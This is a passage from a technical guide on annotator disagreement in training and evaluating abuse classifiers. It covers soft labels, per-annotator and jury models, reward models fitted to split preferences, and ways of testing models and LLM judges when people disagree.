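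Soft labels are most useful when managers want to queue comments that only a minority would flag. If two annotators in ten recognise a coded threat, a model trained on the majority label learns to score it near 0, while a model trained on the soft label learns to score it near 0.2. Managers can then set the queue's threshold at 0.2.

The evidence that soft labels also make better classifiers is mixed. Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives in Play*, trained two language models on four datasets and measured macro-F1, which combines precision and sensitivity for each category and gives rare and common categories equal weight. On a corpus of hate speech from the social network Gab, one model scored 72.3 with soft labels and 48.6 with majority labels. About 91% of the test posts were not hateful, so a model that called every post not hateful would have scored 47.8, and the version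 trained on majority labels had learned almost nothing. Majority labels probably didn't cause this failure, since other researchers have used them on the same corpus to train a model that found 69% of the hateful posts.

On a dataset of abusive conversations with chatbots, one of the two models scored 61.2 when trained on majority labels and 49.0 when trained on soft labels. Muscato and colleagues attribute this to annotators disagreeing less in that dataset, which left little for soft labels to add. But the other model did better with soft labels, scoring 57.7 compared with 45.1 for majority labels.

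### Closer on contested comments, further off on unanimous ones

A study from November 2026 looked separately at comments that divided annotators and comments that did not. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled that dialect's comments as sexist or not, and they split on 34% of them. The researchers trained two Arabic language models on majority labels, on soft labels and on each annotator's labels separately. They measured how far each prediction was from the annotators' actual split by the Manhattan distance:

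distance = 2 |s − ŝ|

Here *s* is the share of annotators who called the comment sexist and *ŝ* is the predicted share, so the distance ranges from 0 to 2.

Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' labels on contested comments than majority labels did in seven of eight comparisons, one for each combination of model and test set. On unanimous comments, they moved predictions further away in six of the eight. The gains slightly outweighed the losses, and the average distance across the three dialects fell from 0.508 with majority labels to 0.486 with soft labels. It fell to 0.470 with separate outputs for each annotator. Neither method clearly changed how well the models predicted the majority's answer.

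In theory a soft label doesn't have this drawback, because the best prediction for a unanimous comment is still 0 or 1. But the model has to identify from the wording which comments people will disagree about, and it hardly could. Given one contested and one unanimous comment, the models trained on soft labels picked out the contested one 60% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and about 59% for a simple word-counting model. They therefore gave intermediate scores to too many comments. One of them treated 56% of the Egyptian comments as contested when only 25% were. For the forum's team, a score of 0.6 would not be a reliable sign that annotators would disagree.

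Each comment had three annotators, so one person's indecision could turn a unanimous comment into a contested one. Some of the contested comments may therefore not have been very controversial. The researchers also used a different criterion for each kind of label when choosing the final version of each model, which may explain part of the difference.

Bazaid and Zubiaga also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on the task without training it, giving it the annotators' definition of sexism and a few examples. It predicted the majority label slightly better than the trained models, but it flagged many more comments as sexist. They examined 89 comments that it wrongly flagged and both trained models classified correctly. Of these, 35 gave religious advice or advice about modesty, and all three annotators had labelled 23 of the 35 not sexist. The trained models had learned which advice of this kind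 local annotators considered sexist. However, they missed sexism without insults, such as the claim that a wife's duty is to obey, more often than GPT-5.6 Terra did.

### A separate output for each annotator

A soft label doesn't show who disagreed, so a model trained on soft labels has the same target for comments 3 and 4 in the earlier table of six annotators. A model has to predict each annotator's answer to learn that only comment 3 divides people by their experience of threats.

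Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built such a model. A shared language model turns the text into a list of numbers, and each annotator has a small output layer, called a head, that turns those numbers into a prediction of that person's label. The loss adds up the errors over the labels that exist:

loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(yᵢⱼ, pⱼ(xᵢ))

In this formula, yᵢⱼ is annotator *j*'s label for comment *i*, pⱼ(xᵢ) is the prediction of that annotator's head, and ℓ is the cross-entropy. The inner sum covers only the people who labelled the comment, so no annotator has to label every comment. If the team needs a single answer, it takes a majority vote of the heads' predictions.

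The researchers tested this on the Gab corpus, in which 18 annotators had labelled 27,665 posts, usually three to a post. The model with 18 heads, one for each annotator, predicted the majority label better than a model trained on majority labels, with an F1 score of 59.5 against 57.3, and took 22 minutes to train instead of 20. Training 18 separate models took 158 minutes and lowered the score to 53.5, because some annotators had labelled too few posts to train a model alone.

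F1 rose slightly, but the model with 18 heads missed more of the posts that most annotators considered hateful, which would matter on the forum. Its precision rose from 50% to 59%, while its sensitivity fell from 69% to 60%. A team worried about missed threats could flag a comment if a third of the heads flag it, instead of half.

The spread of the heads' answers also helps predict the model's errors. Their variance, which can be at most 0.25, averaged 0.170 when the model's majority answer was wrong and 0.049 when it was right. A "not hateful" verdict was more likely to be wrong when the heads were split, so the forum could still send those comments to a moderator.

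This design works poorly when annotators have few labels or the category is rare. On Reddit posts labelled for six emotions by 82 people, it beat the model trained on majority labels on only two. Annotators had marked between 1.6% and 4% of posts with any given emotion, and some heads had no positive examples. After the researchers dropped the 29 people with fewer than 1,000 labels, it did better on four emotions, though the score ranges still overlapped. Dropping people is an awkward remedy because those who labelled least may include the people who were hardest to recruit. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators who tend to agree and trains one output per group. This outperformed both majority labels and individual modelling, and took less computation than a model for every annotator.

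With thousands of annotators, most models represent each annotator with an embedding, a short list of numbers that training adjusts to help predict that person's labels. People who label alike end up with similar embeddings. In Xu and Jurgens's notation, the model predicts p(yᵢⱼ | hᵢ, eⱼ), where hᵢ represents the comment and eⱼ the annotator. All annotators share one output layer, so the model can learn about a person with few labels from similar annotators. The loss is the same sum over individual labels. Some models add a second term, λ D(observed split, predicted split), which penalises errors in the predicted overall split of an item's labels, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

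### Choosing whose simulated votes count

Once a model can predict each annotator's ratings, somebody has to decide which predictions to use. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which the developer makes this choice openly by specifying who fills the twelve seats on a jury. The developer might ask for six women and six men, or reserve four seats for people from a group that a comment attacks. The software draws annotators who fit the seats, predicts how each would rate the comment, and averages the ratings. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median result and how often the verdict changed.

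The model combines a language model with a recommender network of the kind used to suggest films. It learns one embedding for the comment, one for the annotator and one for each group the annotator belongs to, and minimises the squared error between real and predicted ratings. The researchers trained it on 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Each comment had five ratings, and most people had rated about 20 comments. The model's predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that gives each comment a single answer for everybody.

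The composition of the jury can decide the outcome. Suppose 80% of people who have received threats would flag a comment, and 20% of other people would. If four of the 12 jurors have received threats, about 4.8 jurors would flag it, and the comment passes. If eight have, about 7.2 would flag it, and the comment goes to a moderator. When 18 moderators of online communities composed their own juries, they gave non-white jurors 2.9 times as large a share as the dataset did, and non-binary jurors 31.5 times as large a share. These juries changed 14% of the classifications. The experiment did not test whether the communities preferred the new results.

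Jury learning has the advantage of making developers choose explicitly whose judgments the model follows, whereas a majority vote leaves this to whoever happened to label the data. But the jurors are simulations of people who each rated about 20 comments and never agreed to judge the rest. With so little data on each person, the model has to rely on information about the groups that person belongs to, and Xu and Jurgens warn that such predictions may reflect stereotypes. Drawing many juries limits the effect of a few badly modelled jurors, but does not correct an error that affects most of them.

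The developer also keeps the authority to decide. A jury with eight simulated targets of abuse gives no actual target a say, and the company can change the seats if the queue gets too long. Gordon and colleagues imagine a developer who lets community members try out different juries and agree on one. The forum's company could likewise let the targets' panel set the jury's composition. The company would first have to ask annotators whether they have received threats, since the software can only fill seats by characteristics in the data.

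### The 2025 competition

Leonardelli and colleagues compared many of these approaches in LeWiDi 2025 (Learning With Disagreements), to which 15 teams submitted predictions. One task was to predict each item's soft label, and the other was to predict each annotator's answer.

The organisers scored soft labels on unordered categories by Manhattan distance. For ratings on a scale they used Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how much probability has to move and how many steps it has to move. If every annotator rated a remark 1 for sarcasm, confident predictions of 2 and 6 have Wasserstein distances of 1 and 5, but both have a Manhattan distance of 2. For individual answers, the organisers used the share of wrong predictions for categories and the average error as a fraction of the scale's length for ratings. Zero is perfect on every measure, but scores from different datasets are not comparable.

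The table gives the best team's score, followed by the score for always giving the most frequent answer in the training data.

| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Soft labels: best team / most frequent | Individual answers: best team / most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 0.746 / 1.170 | 0.156 / 0.239 |
| Irony in nine languages, yes or no | 18,778 | 506 | 0.422 / 0.518 | 0.289 / 0.316 |
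| Similarity of two questions, −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 0.983 / 3.231 | 0.080 / 0.362 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, three labels | 500 | 4 | 0.233 / 0.595 | 0.124 / 0.345 |

A team called Opt-ICL came first overall in both tasks and scored best on the sarcasm and irony datasets. It further trained a large language model, first on more than 40 datasets with a lot of disagreement and then on each competition dataset, and gave it as many of an annotator's earlier answers as would fit in the prompt. Another team, twinhter, scored best on the two small datasets with a much smaller model trained on pairs of a text and an annotator. The leader's margin over the runner-up was statistically significant on all four datasets for individual answers, but on none of them for soft labels.

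Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) came second overall without training a model, as they describe in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*. They showed GPT-4o ten of an annotator's past answers, asked it to predict the next one, and combined the predictions for all the item's annotators into a soft label. Adding the annotators' written explanations to the prompt cut the distance from 0.44 to 0.38 on the inference dataset. The method reproduced personal habits well, such as one annotator's frequent use of 0, but it often predicted unanimity where people had disagreed. For example, annotators disagreed about whether "How old are you?" was an ironic reply to somebody recalling the days when a silver rupee was a day's salary, though more than half thought it was. The method also needs a separate request to the language model for every annotator and item, so a large forum would require many requests.

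All three leading teams first predicted each annotator's answers, then derived the soft labels from those predictions. Annotators' past answers helped more than their demographic details, which made almost no difference to the winner's results. However, another team found that including nationality and ethnicity improved a smaller model.

The irony dataset is the most similar to the forum's data, because hundreds of annotators each labelled a fraction of the items. On that dataset, the winning team got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most frequent answer. No other team did significantly better than that guess. The impressive results came from datasets in which the same four people had labelled every item and explained their answers, and those test sets had only 50 items each. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training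 data, so the competition did not show whether any method can predict a new annotator's answers.

### What a single reward hides

Preference data runs into the same problem when developers train one reward model on everybody's choices. The gap between two rewards predicts annotators' choices by a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training minimises −ln P for the choices people made. If 60% of annotators prefer A, the loss is −0.6 ln P − 0.4 ln(1 − P), which has the same form as the soft-label loss and is lowest at P = 0.6. Solving for the gap gives:

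r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

A gap of 0.41 could come from annotators who each slightly prefer A and pick B four times in ten, or from a group in which 60% always want a blunt answer (A) and 40% always want a gentle one (B). *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) makes the general point that fitting one Bradley–Terry model treats differences between users as noise around a shared ranking. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), one user wants a formal reply and another a casual one, so the two replies get nearly equal rewards and the model satisfies neither user. With a 60–40 split, further training favours the blunt answer for everyone, including the 40% who always want a gentle one.

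### Why fitting one reward amounts to a Borda count

With three or more answers, a single reward model fitted to annotators' preferences can rank an answer above one that most annotators prefer to it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that such a model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an annotator prefers the answer to each alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

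The loss is lowest, and training stops changing an answer's reward, when the answer's predicted wins, added up over all its comparisons, equal its actual wins. Raising an answer's reward raises its predicted chance of winning every comparison, so an answer with more actual wins gets a higher reward, whichever opponents it beat.

Suppose three annotators rank three answers A > B > C, and two rank them B > C > A. A beats B by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin, so a rule that compares answers by majority picks A. In Borda points (two, one and zero), the result is different:

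| Answer | From three annotators (A > B > C) | From two annotators (B > C > A) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons gives B a reward about 0.31 higher than A's. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, even though 60% of the annotators chose A.

B is a compromise, but the developers never decided to prefer compromises. The result also depends on which answers they happened to include. Without C, A wins by 60 to 40, so adding a poor answer that nobody ranks first changes the winner. Annotators can also manipulate the result. If A's three supporters pretend to prefer C to B, A wins with six points, to five for C and four for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

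Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. In another of the paper's examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This spares the majority a small nuisance, but some poorer students don't find out how they could afford college. The researchers proved that no method can always identify the option with the highest average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. A developer who wants to know whether a minority feels strongly has to ask about that separately.

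### Distributional, group and personal rewards

One remedy is to learn a range of scores for each answer. In distributional preference learning, which the same researchers proposed, the model estimates a mean score μ and a spread σ, and the loss when an annotator prefers A to B is:

loss = −ln Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the loss is low when A's score very probably exceeds B's. The team can take a wide spread as a sign that something missing from the data, such as who was choosing, affects how people judge the answer.

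The researchers tried this on Anthropic's data, in which some comparisons rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labelling which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A distributional model did so for 13% when each answer's score was taken from near the bottom of its predicted range. When average scores were used instead, the same model did so for 32%, so the benefit came from the pessimistic scoring. With either scoring method, its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. The test involved two instructions rather than two groups of people, and it covered only reward models, not chatbots trained with them. Pessimistic scoring also has the drawback of favouring bland answers over ones that some people love and others dislike.

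If a developer knows which groups disagree, it can train for the group that the chatbot serves worst. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) names MaxMin-RLHF and Group Robust Preference Optimization as methods that do this. In the example with five annotators, such a rule would pick B, because A leaves two people with their last choice. But the rule needs group labels, so it would not help the poorer students if nobody had recorded family income. A small group with few or careless labels can also determine how the whole model behaves.

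A developer can also train a separate reward model for each annotator. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits a set of shared reward components *V*, which might come to represent qualities like brevity or warmth, and a list of weights wₙ for each annotator. The reward for annotator *n* is wₙ · V, which replaces the common reward in the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The personal reward models are then candidates for a jury.

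Personal rewards need data from each person. In tests on summaries of Reddit posts, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used 100 or 150 comparisons from each user in the training group and 50 from each new user. At a minute per comparison, a new user would spend 50 minutes on them. *PerSPL* (2026) reduces this work by having the model predict a user's opinion of further answers and train on the predictions it is confident about, which may reinforce confident mistakes. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes another method, SynthesizeMe, in which a language model writes a description of the user from past choices. The user could read and correct this description, which is hard to do with a list of weights. Either way, the company holds a profile of each person's tastes and possibly politics.

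It is also not yet clear how well personal rewards work. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of answers that are equally good in general and differ only in whether they suit a particular user, and the leading models struggled. A developer can check its own system with a control from *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), which predicts a user's choices with that user's reward and again with the reward of a random other user. If the two do equally well, the extra data has not improved the predictions.

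### When one answer is right

A chatbot can answer two people differently, but a forum has to show or hide a comment for everybody. Learning a separate reward for each person doesn't help with that decision, and a forum that models each annotator separately still has to make it.

A majority label or a Dawid–Skene estimate is a sensible training target when the question has a factual answer, such as whether a comment contains a street address, and most errors are careless. A majority label also discards little information when annotators nearly always agree, and it may be the only option if the annotation firm did not store each annotator's answers.

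The forum's main classifier should predict whether a comment breaks a written rule. Posters can then learn which rule they broke and appeal, which they could not do if the classifier predicted how many annotators took offence. The team should correct mistaken labels and unclear wording before training, because averaging a mistake into a soft label would teach the model part of the error. If some comments remain borderline under a clear rule, a soft label records that better than a forced yes or no.

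The team needs a second model for the separate answers to "Do you personally find this abusive?" If enough people who have received threats answer the question, the team can train one output on their answers and another on everybody else's. A comment that only the first output flags would go to a moderator, who applies the written rule, so the second model can draw attention to a coded threat but cannot remove a comment. These extra comments count towards the daily maximum that moderators agreed with managers, so the team should run the model on old comments to measure how many it would add before switching it on.

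## Testing a model when people disagree

The usual test compares a model's answers with majority labels. If annotators split three to two, the model gets full credit for giving the majority's answer, and the score doesn't show that two of the five disagreed. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) noted that researchers were starting to keep several annotations per item and use them in modelling, and called for using them in testing too.

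### How one correct answer flatters a model

A forum has to either remove a comment or leave it up, so its managers need to know what share of people would agree with the model's decision. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate this share by comparing the model with each annotator's primary label, the answer that person would give most often if asked repeatedly. They didn't simply count the answers annotators gave, because some of those answers are slips.

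To estimate how common slips are, they used comments that the same person had labelled twice. If *p* is the chance that an answer to a yes-or-no question is a slip, two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip. The rate *r* at which people contradict themselves is therefore:

r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

On a large toxicity dataset from Google's Jigsaw unit, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments that 55% to 60% of them called toxic, so *p* is about 0.177. If a share *s* of annotators call a comment toxic, the share who hold that view after removing slips is:

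s* = (s − p) / (1 − 2p)

For a comment with six "toxic" votes out of ten, this gives about 65%. A model that labels the comment toxic therefore agrees with about 65% of people, but the usual test would count its label as correct.

The adjustment lowered a popular toxicity model's ROC AUC, the chance that it scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, from 0.973 to 0.726. Its sensitivity fell from 83% to 50%. Even a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's answer, and so scores 1 on the usual test, had an adjusted ROC AUC of 0.734. Its adjusted accuracy would be 63% on the credibility of news articles and 80% on adult content. It did better on questions with less room for opinion, with 91% for recognising everyday objects in pictures and 99.7% for telling apart the meanings of a word.

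Gordon and colleagues describe these as the highest scores any classifier could reach. That is true of accuracy, but the real model's adjusted sensitivity was slightly higher than the imaginary one's, because a model can always catch more toxic comments by flagging more comments overall. The accuracy ceiling is still useful, and the forum's team can estimate it from a pilot before training a model. If the ceiling is 70%, clarifying the rule will help more than improving the model.

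The researchers checked their method on 577 comments that some annotators had each labelled at least three times, which revealed those people's usual answers. The adjustment closed only 27% of the gap in accuracy between an ordinary test and one based on the usual answers. It also applies one slip rate to everybody who labelled similar comments. If 20% of annotators recognise a coded threat and the slip rate for such comments is 15%, the formula reduces the 20% to 7%, as if most of those people had clicked the wrong button. But people who have received threats may give the same answer every time, so the team should estimate the slip rate for this group separately.

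### More comments or more annotators

Testing a model against several people's answers costs more per comment. With N comments and K annotators for each, the team pays for N × K labels. If an annotator labels 50 comments an hour, 5,000 labels take 100 hours of work. Those labels could cover 1,000 comments with five annotators each or 125 comments with 40 each.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) used simulations to find which combinations most reliably identify the better of two models. They worked out how people's answers typically split in real datasets and generated artificial items with similar splits. Model A answered as a randomly chosen annotator would. Model B did the same but with 30% noise mixed into its probabilities, which made it worse by design. The table shows the smallest number of labels needed to detect the difference at the 0.05 level. Accuracy compares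 majority answers, while total variation is the Manhattan distance between the model's split and the annotators' split.

| Dataset | Accuracy: labels needed (K) | Total variation: labels needed (K) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| DICES | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| D3 | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Posts about jobs, 5 categories | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
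| Posts about jobs, 12 categories | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

For every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one measure, nearly always with more than ten annotators per item. But accuracy usually worked best with one or two. In the simulation, each model also answers K times per item, as a chatbot can, and with many answers even the noisy model's majority answer tends to be right. The models' accuracy scores are then close, and having fewer items makes them less stable. In a run with 2,500 labels and 20% noise, Pandita and colleagues found that accuracy ranked the better model first 86% of the time with 2,500 items and one annotator each, 70% with 500 items and five annotators each, and 48% with 50 items and 50 annotators each, counting ties as failures. With 50 annotators per item, total variation still ranked the better model first 80% of the time.

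In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend using more items to test a model against the majority vote and more annotators to capture the range of opinion. They think the usual one to five annotators are often too few. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) found that even five to ten responses per item were not enough for many common measures.

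The figure of 1,000 labels is a best case. It applies to the most favourable measure and a fairly large difference between the models. It also assumes that the labels are independent, which is rarely true because most annotators label many items.

### Why it matters who gave each label

Some of the same researchers dropped the assumption of independence in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, May 2026). They repeatedly took random samples from real labels. In one version they sampled annotators and kept each person's answers together, and in another they sampled answers separately for each item, ignoring who had given them. They made the worse model by randomly changing 30% of its answers.

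On DICES, where every annotator rated every conversation, telling the models apart by accuracy took 5,000 labels, with 40 annotators per conversation, whether or not the researchers tracked who gave each label. The p-value was 0.045 when they tracked annotators and 0.019 when they did not, so ignoring identity made the same amount of data look more conclusive. In the toxicity data, the same people had labelled all 20 comments in a batch, and keeping the batches together raised the number of labels needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500. Smaller differences between models were even harder to detect. When the researchers changed only 20% of the answers on DICES and tracked annotators, accuracy did not separate the models even with 50,000 labels, although it gave a significant result with 25,000 when they ignored identity.

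Suppose annotators differ in strictness, and the share of comments they flag has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If five people label all 1,000 comments, the average share flagged will typically be off by about 10/√5, or 4.5 points, because of which five the firm happened to hire. Treating the 5,000 labels as if they came from 5,000 different people would give an error of 10/√5,000, or 0.14 points. Having the same five people label more comments wouldn't reduce the error, because a strict annotator is strict on the new comments too. Dividing the work among 40 people would reduce it to 1.6 points.

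### Choosing between 1,000 × 5 and 125 × 40

In either design, the forum's team could have 40 annotators label 125 comments each. In the first, the annotators mostly see different comments, and in the second they all see the same ones.

| | 1,000 comments × 5 | 125 comments × 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error for a model that is right 80% of the time | ±2.5 points | ±7 points |
| Chance of the wrong majority when 60% of people would flag a comment | 32% | 10% |
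| Chance that nobody flags a comment that 20% of people would flag | 33% | About 0.01% |
| Threats in the test, if one comment in 50 is a threat | 20 | 2 or 3 |

The margins in the first row include only the uncertainty from which comments happen to be in the test. For its main classifier, which applies a written rule, the team would choose 1,000 comments with five annotators each. Annotators who apply a clear rule should agree on most comments, and the team needs enough threats in the test to see whether the model finds them. For the second model, which predicts who would personally find a comment abusive, the team needs 125 comments with 40 annotators each. If one person in five sees a comment as a threat, a group of five annotators would often include no one who does, and the team could not tell whether the model had predicted this correctly. The team can add known threats to the smaller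 test, as long as it reports them separately.

The two simulation studies disagree about how many labels and annotators accuracy on DICES requires. The first found that it needed 1,000 labels, with one annotator per conversation. The second found that it needed 5,000 labels, with 40 annotators per conversation, which is the 125 × 40 design. The studies generated answers and errors in different ways, and neither collected new labels to test its advice. The researchers have published their simulator, so the team can run it on its pilot labels before ordering the rest.

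### Reporting the results

Suppose the main classifier produced the results below on the larger test. The fourth column gives the share of individual annotators' answers that the model matched, and the last column gives the highest share that any model could match by giving one answer per comment.

| Annotators' split | Comments | Matches the majority | Matches individual answers | Best possible |
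|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 700 | 95% ± 1.6 | 95% | 100% |
| 4 to 1 | 180 | 80% ± 5.8 | 68% | 80% |
| 3 to 2 | 120 | 60% ± 8.8 | 52% | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 88% ± 2.0 | 85% | 92% |

A conventional report would give only the 88%. The breakdown shows that the model does well where people agree and is not much better than chance on the most contested comments, so managers might send those to a moderator. The categories are approximate, because some comments on which all five annotators agreed would have divided a larger group.

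The team should also compare the model with each group of annotators. It might match 86% of the answers from people who have never received threats and 80% of the answers from people who have. If only eight of the 40 annotators have received threats, one unusual person could shift the 80% noticeably, even if the eight gave 1,000 answers between them. The team also needs to break down the model's mistakes by who wrote the comment and whom it attacks, since a model can agree equally well with all annotators and still miss most threats against one group.

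*De-biasing "bias" measurement* shows that many common measures of gaps between groups are statistically biased, which makes the gaps easy to exaggerate. For example, if a model is right 80% of the time for each of five groups, and the test has 100 comments about each, the highest and lowest scores will still differ by about 9 percentage points on average. The team would find a "disparity" in nearly every test, so it has to report how large a gap chance alone would produce.

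The resampling method from the follow-up study can supply the intervals:

1. Before the test, write down the measure, the groups, what counts as a contested comment, and the smallest difference that would change a decision.
2. Draw as many comments as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Draw annotators in the same way and keep each person's answers together. If annotators worked in batches, draw the batches first.
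3. Calculate every score on this sample for both the old model and the new one, and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.
5. Next to each figure, give the number of comments and the number of people behind it.

If annotators' assignments overlap irregularly, the sampling in step 2 will need adapting. A group with very few members should stay in the report with its wide interval, because leaving it out would suggest that the model had no problem with that group.

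### Checking a model that acts as judge

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many developers have a language model rate another model's outputs. They usually validate this judge by gathering human ratings, reducing them to one correct answer per item, and counting how often the judge gives that answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when several ratings are acceptable but raters have to choose one.

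Suppose 40 out of 100 people accept only "abusive" as the label for a comment, 20 accept only "not abusive", and 40 would accept either. If those 40 all pick "not abusive" when forced to choose, it wins by 60 to 40. A judge that answers "abusive" is then marked wrong, although 80 people would accept its answer and only 60 would accept "not abusive". A judge can therefore fail the test just because it chooses differently from people who find both answers acceptable.

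Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual validation method picked judge models that performed up to 31% worse than those chosen this way. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, shows that the result can depend on answers raters would have accepted but could not record. It used toxicity ratings from people who could choose only one answer. The usual method picked the best of five judges if 20% of those who had not chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it. If 30% would have, it picked a judge that matched people's decisions on 55% of comments, while another matched them on 84%.

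The remedy takes little extra work. In the earlier version's simulations, one rating per item with an explicit "both" option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings that each allowed only one answer. The forum's annotators can already mark several answers, so the team only has to keep those answers when it tests a judge.

### Why nine judges can be worth two

Some developers use a panel of models and take a vote, hoping that their mistakes will cancel out. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Kohli, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using datasets with 100 human annotations per item. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on the number of judges *k* and the average correlation *ρ* between their errors:

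effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6, where ρ is the correlation. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below what nine independent judges would have achieved, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. The best single judge did at least as well as the panel.

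Adding human labels works better than adding more model judges. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty programs. Most approved nearly all of the feedback, correct or not. Correcting their ratings with a small amount of human-labelled data worked better than any combination of judges. The forum's team could use the same method, although abuse is harder to check than feedback on code. Suppose a judge flags 12% of new comments. On a sample that people have labelled, it flags 80% of the abusive comments and 5% of the harmless ones. The true share of abusive comments is then about (12 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 9.3%.

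The 80% and the 5% are also estimates, so the final interval should include their uncertainty. According to *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2026), the usual practice is to account for chance variation in which items are in the test, but not for uncertainty about how good the judge is.

### When people hardly agree with each other

A model judge also can't be shown to match human judgement if people give inconsistent answers. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) had models judge whether later astronomy papers had answered certain research questions. To validate the models, a professional annotation team and Mao, a non-expert, labelled the same 90 items without seeing each other's answers. Their agreement was only 0.17 on Cohen's kappa (κ), an agreement coefficient for two raters. Five models had κ values of 0.17 to 0.26 with the professional team, so they agreed with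 it as much as Mao did or slightly more.

Two of the newest models, from different companies, agreed at 0.60. A developer who validated one against the other would have greatly overestimated how reliable the ratings were. Mao concludes that the categories were too vague for anybody to apply consistently, and recommends measuring agreement between people before testing any judge. The study had only two human raters, one of them the researcher, so better-trained annotators might have agreed more.

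Mao also ran two checks that other teams can copy. The first gave the judge evidence from a different question. The share of questions it considered at least partly addressed, or independently raised by other scientists, fell from 74% to 20%, so its verdicts depended on the evidence, but it still approved a fifth of the mismatched pairs. The second replaced the category names with neutral codes and kept the definitions. The judge's agreement with its own earlier answers dropped to 0.57, compared with at least 0.91 when the same instructions were rerun. The forum's team could similarly attach comments to the wrong threads and check that the verdicts change where they should, or rename "possible threat" as "category 2" and check that they stay the same.

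### Simulated annotators

A judge gives one verdict on each item. To estimate how opinion divides, a team could instead run, say, 40 simulated annotators, each a model that answers as a particular person or kind of person would. Jury learning and the system by Ignatev and colleagues both relied on such simulations.

With simulated annotators, nobody has to read death threats for a test, and the team can try a new guideline on thousands of comments overnight. Simulated annotators can also pick out comments that are likely to divide people, so that paid annotators can spend their time on those. They may be more trustworthy for comparing two systems than for measuring either one. In Mao's study, three judges gave very different absolute figures, but none reversed the order of the systems, although some comparisons ended in ties.

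However, simulated annotators are weakest on the comments where a team most needs many people. Ignatev and colleagues' system often predicted unanimity where people had disagreed. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's test, GPT-5.6 Terra labelled religious advice sexist when all three local annotators had said it was not. Kohli's judges gave their own answers instead of imitating different people, so simulated annotators might be more independent than two votes in nine. But 40 characters played by one model still share its gaps in knowledge. If those gaps include the local meaning of a phrase used as a threat in the councillor's town, none of the 40 will flag it.

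A team can test simulated annotators on people whose answers it already has. It hides some of each person's answers, has the model predict them, and compares how the predicted and real answers split, separately for contested and unanimous comments and for each group. The predictions should beat both the most frequent answer and predictions based on another, randomly chosen person's history. Passing this test for one group or one kind of comment is weak evidence about another. To run the test for people who have received threats, the team first needs real answers from them.

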